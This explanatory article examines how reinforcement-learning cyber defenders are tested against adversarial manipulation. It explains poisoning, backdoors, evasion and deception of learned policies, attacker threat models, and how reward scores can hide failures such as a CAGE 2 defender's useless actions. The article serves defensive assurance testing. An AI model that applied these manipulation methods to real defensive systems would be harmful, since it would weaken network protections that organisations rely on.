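# Testing whether a reinforcement-learning cyber defender resists adversarial manipulation

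## What an RL defender does and how it can be manipulated

A reinforcement-learning (RL) cyber defender is a program that watches a network for signs of intrusion and chooses how to respond, such as by cutting a machine off from the others or restoring it from a clean copy. Its designers train it on many simulated attacks, giving it a numerical reward at each step and adjusting it so that choices that led to higher rewards become more likely. The rule that links alerts to responses, called the policy, is learned in this training rather than written by the designers, and is usually a neural network. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute in London class such programs as autonomous cyber defence, meaning systems that protect and repair networks "without direct human tasking", and call RL the leading way to build them. These systems are attractive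 because they can respond faster than most security AI, which detects an intrusion and then waits for a person to act.

A learned policy also gives an intruder something new to attack. Someone who can influence the policy's training or inputs may be able to make the defender ignore a break-in or disrupt the network it protects.

Researchers name the agents by colour, as in war games. The blue agent defends the network, the red agent attacks it, and gray agents represent ordinary users. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), from the US research organisation MITRE and the National Security Agency, include gray agents so that the blue agent cannot succeed by reacting to every event on the network.

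### The rules of CAGE 4

CAGE Challenge 4, or CAGE 4, is a simulated enterprise network that research groups use to compare learned defenders. It comes from the Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, describes CAGE 4's purpose as testing whether several RL agents working together can defend a network too large for one agent.

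TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* divides the network of a fictional military operation into zones. Five blue agents guard seven of them. Four agents guard one zone each, and the fifth guards the three headquarters zones. A contractor's network has no defender, so the red team always keeps a foothold there. The simulator randomly sets how many machines each defended zone has, up to 16, and which services they run. Each complete run of the simulation, called an episode, lasts 500 steps.

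According to CAGE Challenge's *Getting Started*, only the blue team (the defenders) learns, while rule-based programs in the simulator play the attackers and the users. The standard attacker picks each action with fixed probabilities that depend on how far it has got with a given machine. To do damage on a new machine, it has to find the machine (one step), probe its services (one step, or three for a quieter probe), break in (four), gain full privileges (two) and disrupt the service (two). This takes at least ten steps. A blue agent needs five steps to restore a machine, plus two if it inspects the machine first, so it has little time to spare.

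The blue team starts at zero and can only lose points. It loses them when a user cannot work, when a user cannot reach a service or reaches a compromised one, and when the red agent carries out a disruptive attack. CAGE 4 calls its simulated users green, and they have the same role as gray agents elsewhere. The penalties change with the mission. In Operational Zone A, blue normally loses one point when a user fails to do local work, but it loses ten while that zone's mission is active, the same as for a successful attack there. According to CAGE Challenge's *Agents*, most of the reward comes from how blue's action or inaction affects the users. Blue also loses one point for every restoration, a penalty that *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found in the code but not in the published reward tables. A defender's score is its average total over 100 episodes, so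 a published score of −193.68 means about 194 penalty points per 500-step episode.

### One decision, from observation to update

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, whose defender has the score just quoted, define it as seven objects, ⟨S, A, O, R, T, φ, p⟩:

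- S is the set of states. A state is everything that is true of the network at one moment, including which machines the attacker controls.
- A is the set of actions open to the defender.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the network passes from state s to state s′ when the defender takes action a.
- R(s, a) is the reward, a single number.
- O is the set of observations, and φ is the function that turns the true state into the observation the defender receives.
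- p(s₀) is the distribution of starting states.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means the policy receives only the output of φ, not the state itself.

This list has no separate entry for the attacker because in CAGE 4 the scripted red agent and the simulated users are part of T, along with everything else that changes the network's state. A different attacker therefore means a different T, and a policy that scores well under one T is not guaranteed to do so under another.

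Two adjustments bring the definition closer to CAGE 4. The first is to treat the observation as a random draw, because real monitoring misses events and raises false alarms. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) does this for the second CAGE challenge by writing T(s′, o | s, a). The second is to account for five defenders instead of one. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) uses a decentralised version in which each agent has its own observations and actions but all share one reward, so an agent can lose points for something that happened in a zone it cannot observe.

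In TTCP's layout, the agent that guards Operational Zone A observes a list of 92 numbers. They encode the mission phase, the zone's identity and firewall settings, messages from the four other agents, and two yes-or-no entries for each of 16 possible machines, one for a suspicious process and one for a suspicious connection. Suppose the mission in Zone A is active and the connection entry for one machine changes from 0 to 1.

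An alert is weak evidence of an attack. An ordinary user action sets off a false alert about 1% of the time, so if 16 users act at every one of 500 steps, the zone will produce about 80 false alerts per episode. The absence of an alert is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because the attacker's quiet probe raises an alert only one time in four. Singh and colleagues add that the environment does not keep an alert after reporting it, so an agent that keeps no record of past observations loses the information.

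The policy network turns the observation into a score z for every available action. In King and colleagues' defender, the network first computes a numerical summary of each machine and its neighbours, then one score for each pairing of a machine with an action. A standard formula, the softmax, converts scores into probabilities:

π(a | o) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Here π is the policy, and the sum runs over all actions b. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy assigns a probability of 0.6 to restoring the suspicious machine, 0.3 to inspecting it, and 0.1 to all other actions combined. The agent samples an action from these probabilities and, in this example, selects "restore".

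The simulator then moves the network forward and returns a reward. If the red agent was on that machine, the restoration has removed it before it could cost the team ten points per attack. If the alert was false, the team has paid for nothing, and each time the machine's user tries to work during the restoration it may pay ten more. The reward at a single step does not settle which choice was better, since much of the benefit of an early response consists of penalties that never arrive. Training therefore works with the return, the discounted sum of all rewards from a given step on. From the start of an episode it is

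G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ⁴⁹⁹r₄₉₉

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a ten-point penalty that lies 100 steps ahead weighs about 3.7 points in today's decision. (The CAGE 4 score leaves the discount out and simply adds up the penalties.)

The last step is the update. The training program stores the observation, the action and the reward, and when it has collected enough of them it changes the policy. King and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains two neural networks side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return to expect from a given situation. If the critic expected −60 and the episode brought −45, the decision did 15 points better than expected, and this difference is its advantage, Â. PPO compares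 the action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one, as a ratio ρ, and adjusts the network to raise the average of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

The clip function keeps ρ within a small distance ε of 1. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, and the objective removes the incentive to change these probabilities greatly in a single update. After the decision above, the defender would become slightly more likely to choose "restore" in response to that pattern of alerts.

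No part of this loop checks whether the stored observations and rewards reflect what happened on the network or what somebody arranged.

### Poisoning, evasion and deception

Poisoning means manipulating the experience or rewards used to train a policy. For example, an intruder who can edit a company's stored training records might delete the penalties from every episode in which the defender ignored odd behaviour on the payroll server. Training then favours leaving that server alone, even though the intruder never edits the policy directly. One specific result of poisoning is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears.

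In an evasion attack, the attacker manipulates what a deployed policy observes so that it acts wrongly, without interfering with its training. In the example from Operational Zone A, an attacker who could alter the sensor's report before it reached the defender would change the suspicious-connection entry from 1 back to 0. The policy would then choose an action suited to a quiet machine, even though the machine was not quiet.

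Deception misleads the defender through real actions on the network. An attacker might noisily probe a machine it has no interest in while working quietly on a second machine in the same zone. Every alert is accurate, but the defender responds by restoring the first machine. The restore takes five steps and cannot be cancelled, and during those steps the defender can do nothing about the second machine. Users of the first machine also lose work, so the attacker has used the defender's response to do damage.

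Poisoning, evasion and deception can overlap. Poisoning and evasion are defined by when the manipulation happens, during training or in operation, while deception is a method that can be used at either time. In the symbols above, an attacker who falsifies a report changes the output of φ, whereas a deceiver leaves φ intact and steers the network into a state whose accurate observation leads the policy to choose the wrong action.

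In an early experiment, Molina-Markham and colleagues trained a blue agent to defend a ten-machine network against an attacker trying to steal a sensitive file. With some settings, the agent learned to lure the attacker into a fake network, where the attacker stole a fake file. They then let the attacker add actions that resembled those of ordinary users. The blue agent now failed to learn a suitable policy, even with a learning algorithm and settings that had worked before, and the attacker got the real file most of the time. This manipulation was both poisoning, because it took place during training, and deception, because it consisted of real actions on the network. This small demonstration with one algorithm establishes that the effect is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often or how badly other defenders would suffer from it.

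Papers use these terms inconsistently. Molina-Markham and colleagues use "deception" as the general term for poisoning and evasion, partly because they consider an attacker who acts through the network more realistic than one who edits logs. Singh and colleagues call the standard CAGE 4 attacker deceptive because it can recognise and avoid traps.

Using those traps is also called deception, because the defender deceives the attacker. A honeypot is a fake machine or service that a defender sets up to attract intruders, and CAGE 4 lets blue agents install decoy services of this kind. The simulated users never open them, so any contact with one must come from the red agent, and its break-in then fails automatically. A policy that uses this ordinary defensive tool well may still be easy to manipulate.

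### Where the technology stands

Rice and colleagues describe systems already in production in which playbooks, fixed rules that fire on a known sign of attack, isolate a machine or reinstall it without a person in the loop. RL would replace the fixed rule with a learned policy, but they know of no example of this in production. A company could be running one without publishing the fact. CSET and the Turing Institute had earlier found that nobody had deployed any autonomous cyber defence system operationally. *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence* (Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap, 2025), which reviews 55 publications, still treats real-world use as a goal, with research problems left to solve first. DARPA, the US defence research agency, is pursuing that goal through a three-phase programme called CASTLE.

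Nearly all the evidence that RL defenders work comes from simulators and small emulated networks (virtual machines running real software) because, as Rice and colleagues explain, nobody can train an agent against live intrusions on a production network. For the same reason, there is no record of real attacks on RL defenders from which to judge how well they resist them. Anyone who wants to deploy one therefore has to test its resistance first.

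Molina-Markham and colleagues saw this gap in 2021. Their list of future work included "assurance evaluation", meaning methods to determine "the extent to which a RL-enabled defender is protected against adversarial manipulation". Any estimate of that extent depends on what the attacker can do, how the test measures the damage, and how closely the test network resembles the one the defender will protect.

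## How testing a learned policy differs from testing ordinary software

Software engineers test an ordinary program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what the program should do. This depends on having a specification of correct behaviour, a test oracle (a way to tell a pass from a fail), and a measure of coverage, or how much of the program the tests exercised. It also depends on the same test giving the same result each time, and on most old results staying valid when somebody changes an unrelated part of the program. All five conditions weaken when the program is a neural policy, although engineers can still test the software around the policy in the usual way.

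### Why reward is not a specification

A firewall specification might require that no machine on the guest network can reach the payroll server, and a tester can turn that rule directly into a test. The designers of an RL defender write only a reward function, not rules like this for the policy.

Researchers often treat the reward as if it were the specification. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) write in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that earlier studies judged cyber defenders only by their average episode reward and its variance. They trained defenders on several rewards and compared the defenders on a measure that depends on none of those rewards.

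Their simpler environment was Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator in which they set up a chain of 2 to 50 machines. The attacker enters at a fixed point and attacks at 90% of steps, and its attacks never fail. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy. The independent measure, which they call the ground truth score, is the number of machines the attacker holds, counted both in the middle of a step and at its end, whichever is larger:

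Score = max(m_mid, m_end)

The mid-step count matters because the simulator calculates the reward only at the end of each step. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward does not reflect the break-in.

Bates and colleagues compared three sparse rewards, which are given only in a few situations, with two dense ones, which change with every machine lost. For each reward and setting, they trained 25 policies and ran each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The scores below, where lower is better, are averages over all network sizes and over three orders of play (attacker first, defender first, random).

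| Reward | Points per step | Machines the attacker held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if the attacker holds no machine, −1 if it holds all | 2.00 |
| Sparse positive | +1 if the attacker holds no machine | 2.69 |
| Dense negative | −1 per machine held | 6.29 |
| Complex dense negative | −1 per machine held, plus charges for the defender's actions | 6.21 or 7.63 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker holds all machines | 10.29 |

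(The complex dense reward has two values because the paper's overall average does not match its breakdown by network size.)

Someone looking only at the rewards would have missed much of this. When the attacker moved first, the sparse negative policies earned an average return of 0.0, the best possible, even though the attacker held an average of 9.3 machines in networks that averaged 17.4. In the same setting, the sparse positive policies earned 100 out of 100, even though the attacker held at least one machine during part of about nine in every ten steps.

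Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards tied to the defender's goal as the default, but their counts of the defenders' actions give some reason for caution. When the attacker moved first, the sparse positive policies restored a machine at all 100 steps, compared with about 81 steps for the complex dense policies. A defender that did this in an office would be close to unusable because restorations interrupt people's work. Neither the sparse reward nor the independent score counted these interruptions, since the setup has no simulated users.

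The second environment, MiniCAGE, is a faster version of the second CAGE challenge (CAGE 2), with 13 machines divided into user, enterprise and operational subnets. The attacker takes the shortest route to a critical operational server. Here the choice between rewards is much less clear:

| Measure | Sparse positive reward | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines the attacker held, average | 1.29 | 1.41 |
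| Machines the attacker held, worst 5% of cases | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access to enterprise machines, count per episode | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| CAGE 2 reward per step, mean | −1.37 | −0.99 |
| CAGE 2 reward per step, median | −0.97 | −1.09 |

The sparse positive policies kept the attacker mostly on user machines, but they let it disrupt the operational server about nine times as often as the other policies did. Bates and colleagues still prefer the sparse positive policies, and suggest that better-tuned training might remove the extra disruptions. A company whose business stops when that server stops would probably prefer the other policies. Neither the reward nor the independent score can settle which choice is right, so someone has to decide which harms matter and how much, and write that down before the test.

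A high reward can also hide poor decisions. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined two of the best entries to CAGE 2. About 56% of the winning defender's actions were attempts to remove the attacker from a machine without restoring the machine. This works only where the attacker has ordinary user access, which was true for roughly one removal in 200 (0.26% of all the defender's actions). The defender lost no points for useless removals, so the scoring did not discourage them.

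### Telling a pass from a fail

*Retromorphic Testing* (2023) defines a test oracle as a mechanism that verifies a system's output for given inputs. Engineers can automate the oracle if they have a detailed specification; otherwise, a person has to check the results by hand.

When the defender of Operational Zone A detects one suspicious connection, it must choose between restoring the machine and inspecting it. There is no list of right answers for this choice. An expert could judge a few such decisions, but would often disagree with colleagues, and one defender makes up to 50,000 decisions in a standard 100-episode evaluation.

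One way around the problem is differential testing, which compares two programs built for the same job. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to RL with a tool called Delta. Delta first searches for outright failures of the policy and records everything the policy does. It then trains a second policy, the challenger, on those records and runs both policies from the same starting points. Whenever the challenger earns more reward, Delta reports a flaw in the original. On five control tasks, including balancing a pole and making a simulated robot walk, Delta found an average of 2,518 flaws per task.

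This would help a cyber tester less than the number suggests. Delta uses the reward as its oracle, so it cannot find a harm the reward leaves out. The method also assumes that the policy and the environment are deterministic. Neither is in CAGE 4, so a challenger could win a single episode by luck. He and colleagues also counted any advantage, however small, as a flaw.

Two other kinds of oracle need no reward. The simpler is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step. For example, a network's owner might require that the contractor's network never have an open connection to Operational Zone A while that zone's mission is active. After every action, a short program reads the firewall settings and checks this condition. A single violation is a failure, even if the episode's return is excellent. Testers can apply this check without knowing the best action.

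Invariants cover only the harms somebody thought to write down, and a defender that never acts would satisfy most of them. A tester therefore also needs to measure how well the defence succeeds.

The other kind of oracle comes from metamorphic testing, which checks how the output changes when the tester changes the input in a known way. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) gives the example of a program that adds two numbers. It should return the same result for (a, b) as for (b, a), and a tester can check this without knowing the sum. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, state the general form for a program P and inputs x and y:

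r_in(x, y) ⇒ r_out(P(x), P(y))

In software testing, a metamorphic relation states how a program's outputs must be related when its inputs are related in a chosen way. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) adapts this to RL by relating the states an agent meets to the actions it takes.

For a cyber defender, a natural test is to rename the machines. Take two machines in Zone A that run the same services and have the same role, and swap their entries in the observation. If the policy gave a probability of 0.6 to restoring the first machine before the swap, it should give 0.6 to restoring the second one after it. Writing σ for the swap, the requirement is

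π(σ(a) | σ(o)) = π(a | o)

An ordinary neural network is not guaranteed to meet this requirement, because it learns separate weights for each position in the list. It may have learned to guard the machine in position 3 well and the machine in position 12 badly because position 12 was often empty in training. An attacker who noticed this would target position 12. A defender that applies the same calculation to every machine and its neighbours, such as King and colleagues', should do much better on this test.

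Another relation is that an agent that solves a hard situation should also solve an easier one. Eniser and colleagues count a failure to do so as a bug, according to *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025). In a cyber version, the tester would give the attacker one fewer foothold and expect the defender to do at least as well. Because chance affects each episode, the tester would have to compare failure rates over many episodes instead of two single runs.

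Passing such tests does not make a policy good. For example, a policy that gave every action the same probability would pass the renaming test. Gross and colleagues point out that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, and that many relations reveal few faults because they test something trivial.

Mutation testing is a way to check whether a set of tests is any good. As *AgentAssay* (2026) explains, engineers plant small faults in a program and count how many of the faulty versions, called mutants, the tests detect. The fraction detected is the mutation score. Lu and colleagues have adapted the technique to deep RL, where faults can occur in the training as well as in the code. For a cyber defender, one mutant could be a policy trained without the penalty for interrupting users. If that policy passes every test, the tests do not detect that harm.

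### Coverage

Engineers can list the lines of an ordinary program that no test has run and write tests to reach them. This measure, called code coverage, gives almost no information about a neural policy, because nearly the whole network takes part in every decision and a single observation runs practically all of the code.

Counting the situations the policy has met doesn't work well as a substitute, because far too many are possible. The alerts in Zone A alone consist of up to 32 yes-or-no entries, which can form about 4.3 billion patterns. The 50,000 decisions in a standard evaluation cover at most about one in 86,000 of them. Most of the missing patterns would rarely arise by themselves, but an attacker may be able to produce some of them on purpose.

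It is also doubtful that covering more situations finds more failures. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzers, programs that generate large numbers of test inputs in search of failures, with plain random testing. They gave each method 12 hours on each of three tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, walking on two legs over rough ground, and driving in a simulated city. To exclude impossible tests, they counted a failure only if another, independently trained policy succeeded from the same starting conditions. (A cyber test needs a similar check, since no defender can stop every attack.)

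On the walking task, the fuzzer MDPFuzz found 11,945 distinct failures and random testing found 8,026. SeqDivFuzz, which tries to cover as many different states as possible, found only 97. This is partly because it is slow and ran only 7,413 tests, but a smaller share of its tests also found failures, 1.3% against 1.8% for random testing.

The five fuzzers and random testing also each found almost entirely different starting conditions that made the policy fail. A tester who fixes the failures found by one method therefore has little reason to think that few others remain.

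More encouragingly, Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the last 25 steps before a failure, and a classifier trained on one method's failures recognised those of the other methods with 93% to 100% accuracy. So the failures had much in common once they were under way. However, a walking robot that is about to fall probably gives clearer warning than a network with an intruder who is avoiding detection, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to cyber defence.

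### Repeatability and the meaning of a clean record

An ordinary program usually gives the same output for the same input, so an engineer can rerun a failed test to find the fault. With an RL defender, chance affects the defender's actions, the alerts, the users and the attacker. Fixing the random seed makes a simulated episode repeat exactly, which helps with diagnosis, but a live network can't be repeated this way. A test result is therefore an estimate of how often something happens, and published CAGE 4 scores contain sampling noise for the same reason.

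Training adds its own randomness. Bates and colleagues trained 25 sparse positive-negative policies with the same recipe. In the 50-machine network with a random order of play, these policies let the attacker hold 18.04 machines on average, while the best of them let it hold 0.94. Test results therefore apply only to the policy tested, and another policy trained the same way needs its own tests. Evaluations can also be hard to reproduce. Claypoole and colleagues ran the official CAGE 2 evaluation script on the published defenders, and their results broadly agreed with the official ones, but they could not reproduce the numbers.

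Suppose a tester has defined failure in advance, for instance as any disruption of a zone during its active mission, and the defender gets through n episodes without one. If its true chance of failing in an episode is p, and the episodes are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

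(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% after 100 episodes without a failure, about 1% after 300, and about 0.1% after about 3,000. A defender that fails in one episode out of 33 could therefore still have a perfect record over the usual 100 CAGE 4 episodes.

The formula is correct, but a buyer is likely to want to know about a wider range of conditions than it covers. It holds only for episodes drawn in the same way as the test episodes. In CAGE 4, that means networks from the same generator, users with the same habits and the same scripted attacker. If the tester used a single network layout for all 100 episodes, the bound applies only to that layout.

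A bound from random episodes also doesn't apply to an opponent who chooses the conditions. For example, a defender might fail whenever three unusual alerts appear in a certain order, which happens by chance in one episode out of 10,000. It has a 97% chance of passing 300 random episodes without a failure, in which case the tester will correctly report an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. But an attacker who discovers the sequence and can trigger it will make the defender fail every time. Even 3,000 random episodes would miss the flaw about three times out of four.

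Kang and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. The same walking policy failed in 1.8% of random tests but in 5.6% of the tests selected by the fuzzer QDFuzz. The same driving policy failed in 6.6% of random tests and 15.2% of those selected by MDPFuzz, though results varied widely between repeated runs. These fuzzers choose only the starting conditions, whereas a network attacker can keep adjusting throughout the episode, so the gap could well be larger for a cyber defender.

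### Old evidence after retraining

When engineers change one module of an ordinary program, they work out which other parts depend on it and rerun the tests for those parts. Earlier test results for the rest of the program remain valid. A neural policy cannot be separated into parts this way. Retraining can alter weights throughout the network, so a change meant to improve the response to one attack may alter the response to any other.

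Kang and colleagues measured this on the walking task. They retrained the policy on the failures each method had found, mixed with ordinary training data, and then searched for failures again. After the policy was retrained on the failures QDFuzz had found, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer failures than before, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more and random testing found 15.1% more. A developer who checked the repair only with QDFuzz would have concluded that the policy had become safer.

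Retraining can introduce new failures even when it lowers the overall failure rate. Retraining on MDPFuzz's failures lowered the rate on 1,000 separate test configurations from 1.6% to 1.3%, but about nine of the 13 remaining failures were regressions, in configurations the old policy had handled. Such damage is not inevitable, since every testing method found fewer failures after retraining on SeqDivFuzz's small but varied set, with reductions ranging from 2% to 80%. But a developer cannot know in advance which result retraining will produce.

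The n in the 3/n bound therefore goes back to zero after each retraining. Three hundred clean episodes with last month's policy do not count towards a bound for this month's. The old test cases are still worth rerunning, especially those that once exposed a failure. An assurance case, the structured argument that a system is acceptable for its stated use, has to identify the exact policy version its evidence describes.

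Test results can also become outdated when the policy is left unchanged. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) warn that a model becomes outdated as its environment diverges from its training data. For example, when a company moves its mail server or adopts a new remote-working tool, its normal traffic changes, and the test distribution no longer matches the network. They advise operators to check regularly for such drift and to plan updates. Each update to an RL policy means testing it again from the start.

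### What ordinary testing can still establish

Most of a deployed defender is conventional software. One program collects logs and turns them into the observation, another carries out the chosen action, and others store the model and its settings. Smith and colleagues recommend examining these parts as in any security assessment, including their interfaces, libraries and data paths. They point out that an intruder could take control of the system without fooling the model, by replacing the saved model file, altering a threshold in a configuration file or changing the data on its way in.

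Engineers know how to test for all of this. They can feed a known set of logs to the observation program and check each of the 92 numbers it produces for Zone A. They can confirm that only authorised accounts can replace the model and that the system rejects a file with the wrong digital signature. They can verify that "restore" acts on the machine the policy selected. The reward function is ordinary code too, and reading it can reveal differences from the documentation, as Rice and colleagues found with CAGE 4's restoration penalty.

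Engineers can also enforce some of the invariants in the deployed system. For example, if two network regions must stay separate, a small filter program between the policy and the firewall can reject any action that would connect them. Engineers can test this program exhaustively, or even prove it correct, because its rule is short and explicit. The guarantee holds for every policy behind the filter, including a poisoned one, as long as no one can bypass or alter the filter. The filter only blocks forbidden actions, so the policy may still fail to choose useful ones.

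Assessing the learned policy requires different materials from assessing the infrastructure that supports it. Smith and colleagues rate access to the training data as a low priority for examining the infrastructure but as critical for judging the model's performance and its resistance to attack. A buyer who receives only the finished product can therefore check much of the infrastructure but rather little of the policy. Even flawless infrastructure does not stop an attacker from deceiving the policy, because deception requires no false data.

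## Which manipulations an attacker can carry out

A tester has to decide which manipulations the attacker may use. An attacker who can rewrite every alert will defeat almost any policy, so the tester learns little about a policy from seeing it fail against such an attacker. To interpret a test result, a reader needs the threat model, which states the attacker's access, knowledge, goal and budget.

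### The parts of a threat model

Access is what the attacker can change, which may be the stored training data, the reward signal, the logs that feed the observation, the weights of the policy network, or only the computer network the defender protects. Some attacks need access at two times. To use a backdoor, for example, an attacker typically has to influence training and later present the trigger to the policy. *TooBadRL* (2025), which plants backdoors in RL agents, assumes an attacker who can do both but does not know the policy network's structure or final weights.

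The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the learning system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to submit inputs and see the results. Gray-box attacks lie in between. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

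An attacker may also know the policy well without knowing what it currently observes. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes attackers who can read observations before altering them from those who alter them without reading them, for example by sending a false signal to a GPS receiver. An intruder on an office network usually knows which events it caused, but not what the defender has counted elsewhere.

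*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) examines what attackers of machine-learning intrusion detectors could realistically know and do. Its most realistic attacker changes real traffic, guesses some of the quantities the detector measures, cannot reach the training data, and gets no feedback from the detector.

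The assumption that an attacker gets no feedback fits an RL defender badly. A detector usually alerts only a human administrator, but Apruzzese and colleagues point out that when a detector is connected to automatic blocking, the attacker can tell whether it was detected. An RL defender is designed to act, so an intruder whose machine gets isolated learns that its recent behaviour looked suspicious. The intruder loses that machine, and may have to spread its probes over days or weeks to avoid other alarms. A realistic test should probably let the attacker get this feedback a small number of times.

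An attacker may want the defender to fail in general or to take a specific wrong action. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for general failure by minimizing the policy's total reward. An attacker who instead wants the defender to isolate the payroll server on payday may succeed without lowering the total reward much. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures an attack by how much it increases safety violations and how well it preserves the reward, because an attack that leaves the reward intact is harder to notice. A tester who looks only for a drop in reward would miss such an attack.

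The budget limits how much the attacker can do. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the limit takes a standard form:

‖δ_t‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ_t is the change to the observation at time t, and the formula means that no single number in the observation may change by more than ε. This limit makes sense for a sensor with some natural error. A network intruder has different limits, such as how many machines it controls, how much time it has, and how much noise it can make before a person investigates.

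### The case for indirect manipulation

Attacks that alter the observation directly are among the most studied in deep RL, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They grew out of work on image classifiers, where an attacker can add faint noise to a picture.

Molina-Markham and colleagues argue that such attacks are unrealistic against a network defender because its observations come from logs, databases and network data, which its owner can protect with cryptography. They add that an attacker able to falsify logs and traffic on a large scale would have little reason to start by fooling the policy, since it could attack the network more directly. They built FARLAND, a framework for training and testing RL defenders, partly to study an alternative to these attacks.

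They conclude that tests should use indirect manipulation, meaning deception through real actions on the network. They also think an attacker could realistically interfere with the defender's actions, for instance by causing an attempt to isolate a machine to fail. Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021) take the same position in *Network Defense is Not a Game*.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* makes a less cautious assumption. It describes its attacker's access as "common and easily satisfied in the real world", because attackers can typically read the policy's states, actions and rewards. This may hold for a game or a pole-balancing task, but an intruder would have to break into the monitoring system to get the same information about a network defender. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force,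 is closer to the FARLAND position. It finds that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against systems with ordinary protections, but warns that an attack developed on a more accessible model may work on the protected one.

FARLAND's authors describe indirect manipulation as two problems. The attacker has its own reward r̂, which is high when the defender does what the attacker wants, and tries to maximise

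E[Σ_t γ^t r̂_t], with actions drawn from π(a | ô)

where ô is an observation the attacker has brought about. The attacker must first decide which ô would bias the policy most. Existing methods for direct attacks can help here, because at this stage ô is only a list of numbers.

It then has to find actions on the network that would produce ô. Suppose a program P, with settings α, simulates the network and everything the attacker might do there. Each run leaves a trace x, a record of what happened. Running P forwards turns actions into observations, but the attacker needs to reason backwards, from the observation it wants to the traces most likely to have produced it:

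p(x | ô; P, α)

Computing these probabilities exactly is usually too hard, so Molina-Markham and colleagues propose estimating them with probabilistic programming tools. For example, if the target observation has six additional web requests, a likely trace might show a compromised machine loading an internal page six times.

The paper's formulation is for an attacker who biases a defender during training, but the same two steps apply to a trained policy. The paper leaves a full investigation to future work, and its training experiment let the attacker add only ordinary-looking actions, so it is unclear how well the complete method works.

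A tester who first finds the observation that would mislead the policy most, and then looks for an action that produces it, may find that no action can. Researchers who study intrusion detectors call the second step the inverse feature-mapping problem. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) says this problem usually prevents attackers from directly applying methods that change only the feature values. It is safer to work out which observations an attacker can produce, and then look for the most misleading one among them.

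*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) gives a formal account of what makes an attack realisable. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises its four groups of constraints, which translate to a network defender roughly as follows:

- The attacker must have a way to make the change.
- The change must leave the attack working. An intruder who stops breaking in has avoided detection, but has also given up.
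- The change must survive any cleaning or filtering of the data before it reaches the policy.
- The result must look plausible to anyone who inspects it.

### A worked example

Consider a very simple defender that counts three kinds of event on each machine during a short period. SSH is a standard way to log in to a machine remotely, and repeated SSH failures may mean that somebody is guessing passwords. The defender isolates the machine if

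0.4 × (SSH failures) + 0.3 × (file copies) − 0.1 × (web requests) − 1.0 > 0

Web requests have a negative weight because, in this invented example, heavy web traffic during training usually meant normal work. The defender has recorded three SSH failures, one file copy and no web requests, so the score is 1.2 + 0.3 − 0 − 1.0 = 0.5, and the defender isolates the machine.

A standard perturbation test might check whether changing each count by at most 1 can reverse this decision. Eighteen combinations lie within that range, excluding those with a negative number of web requests, and three of them reverse the decision. The table shows these three and, for comparison, two observations that the attacker can reach by adding events.

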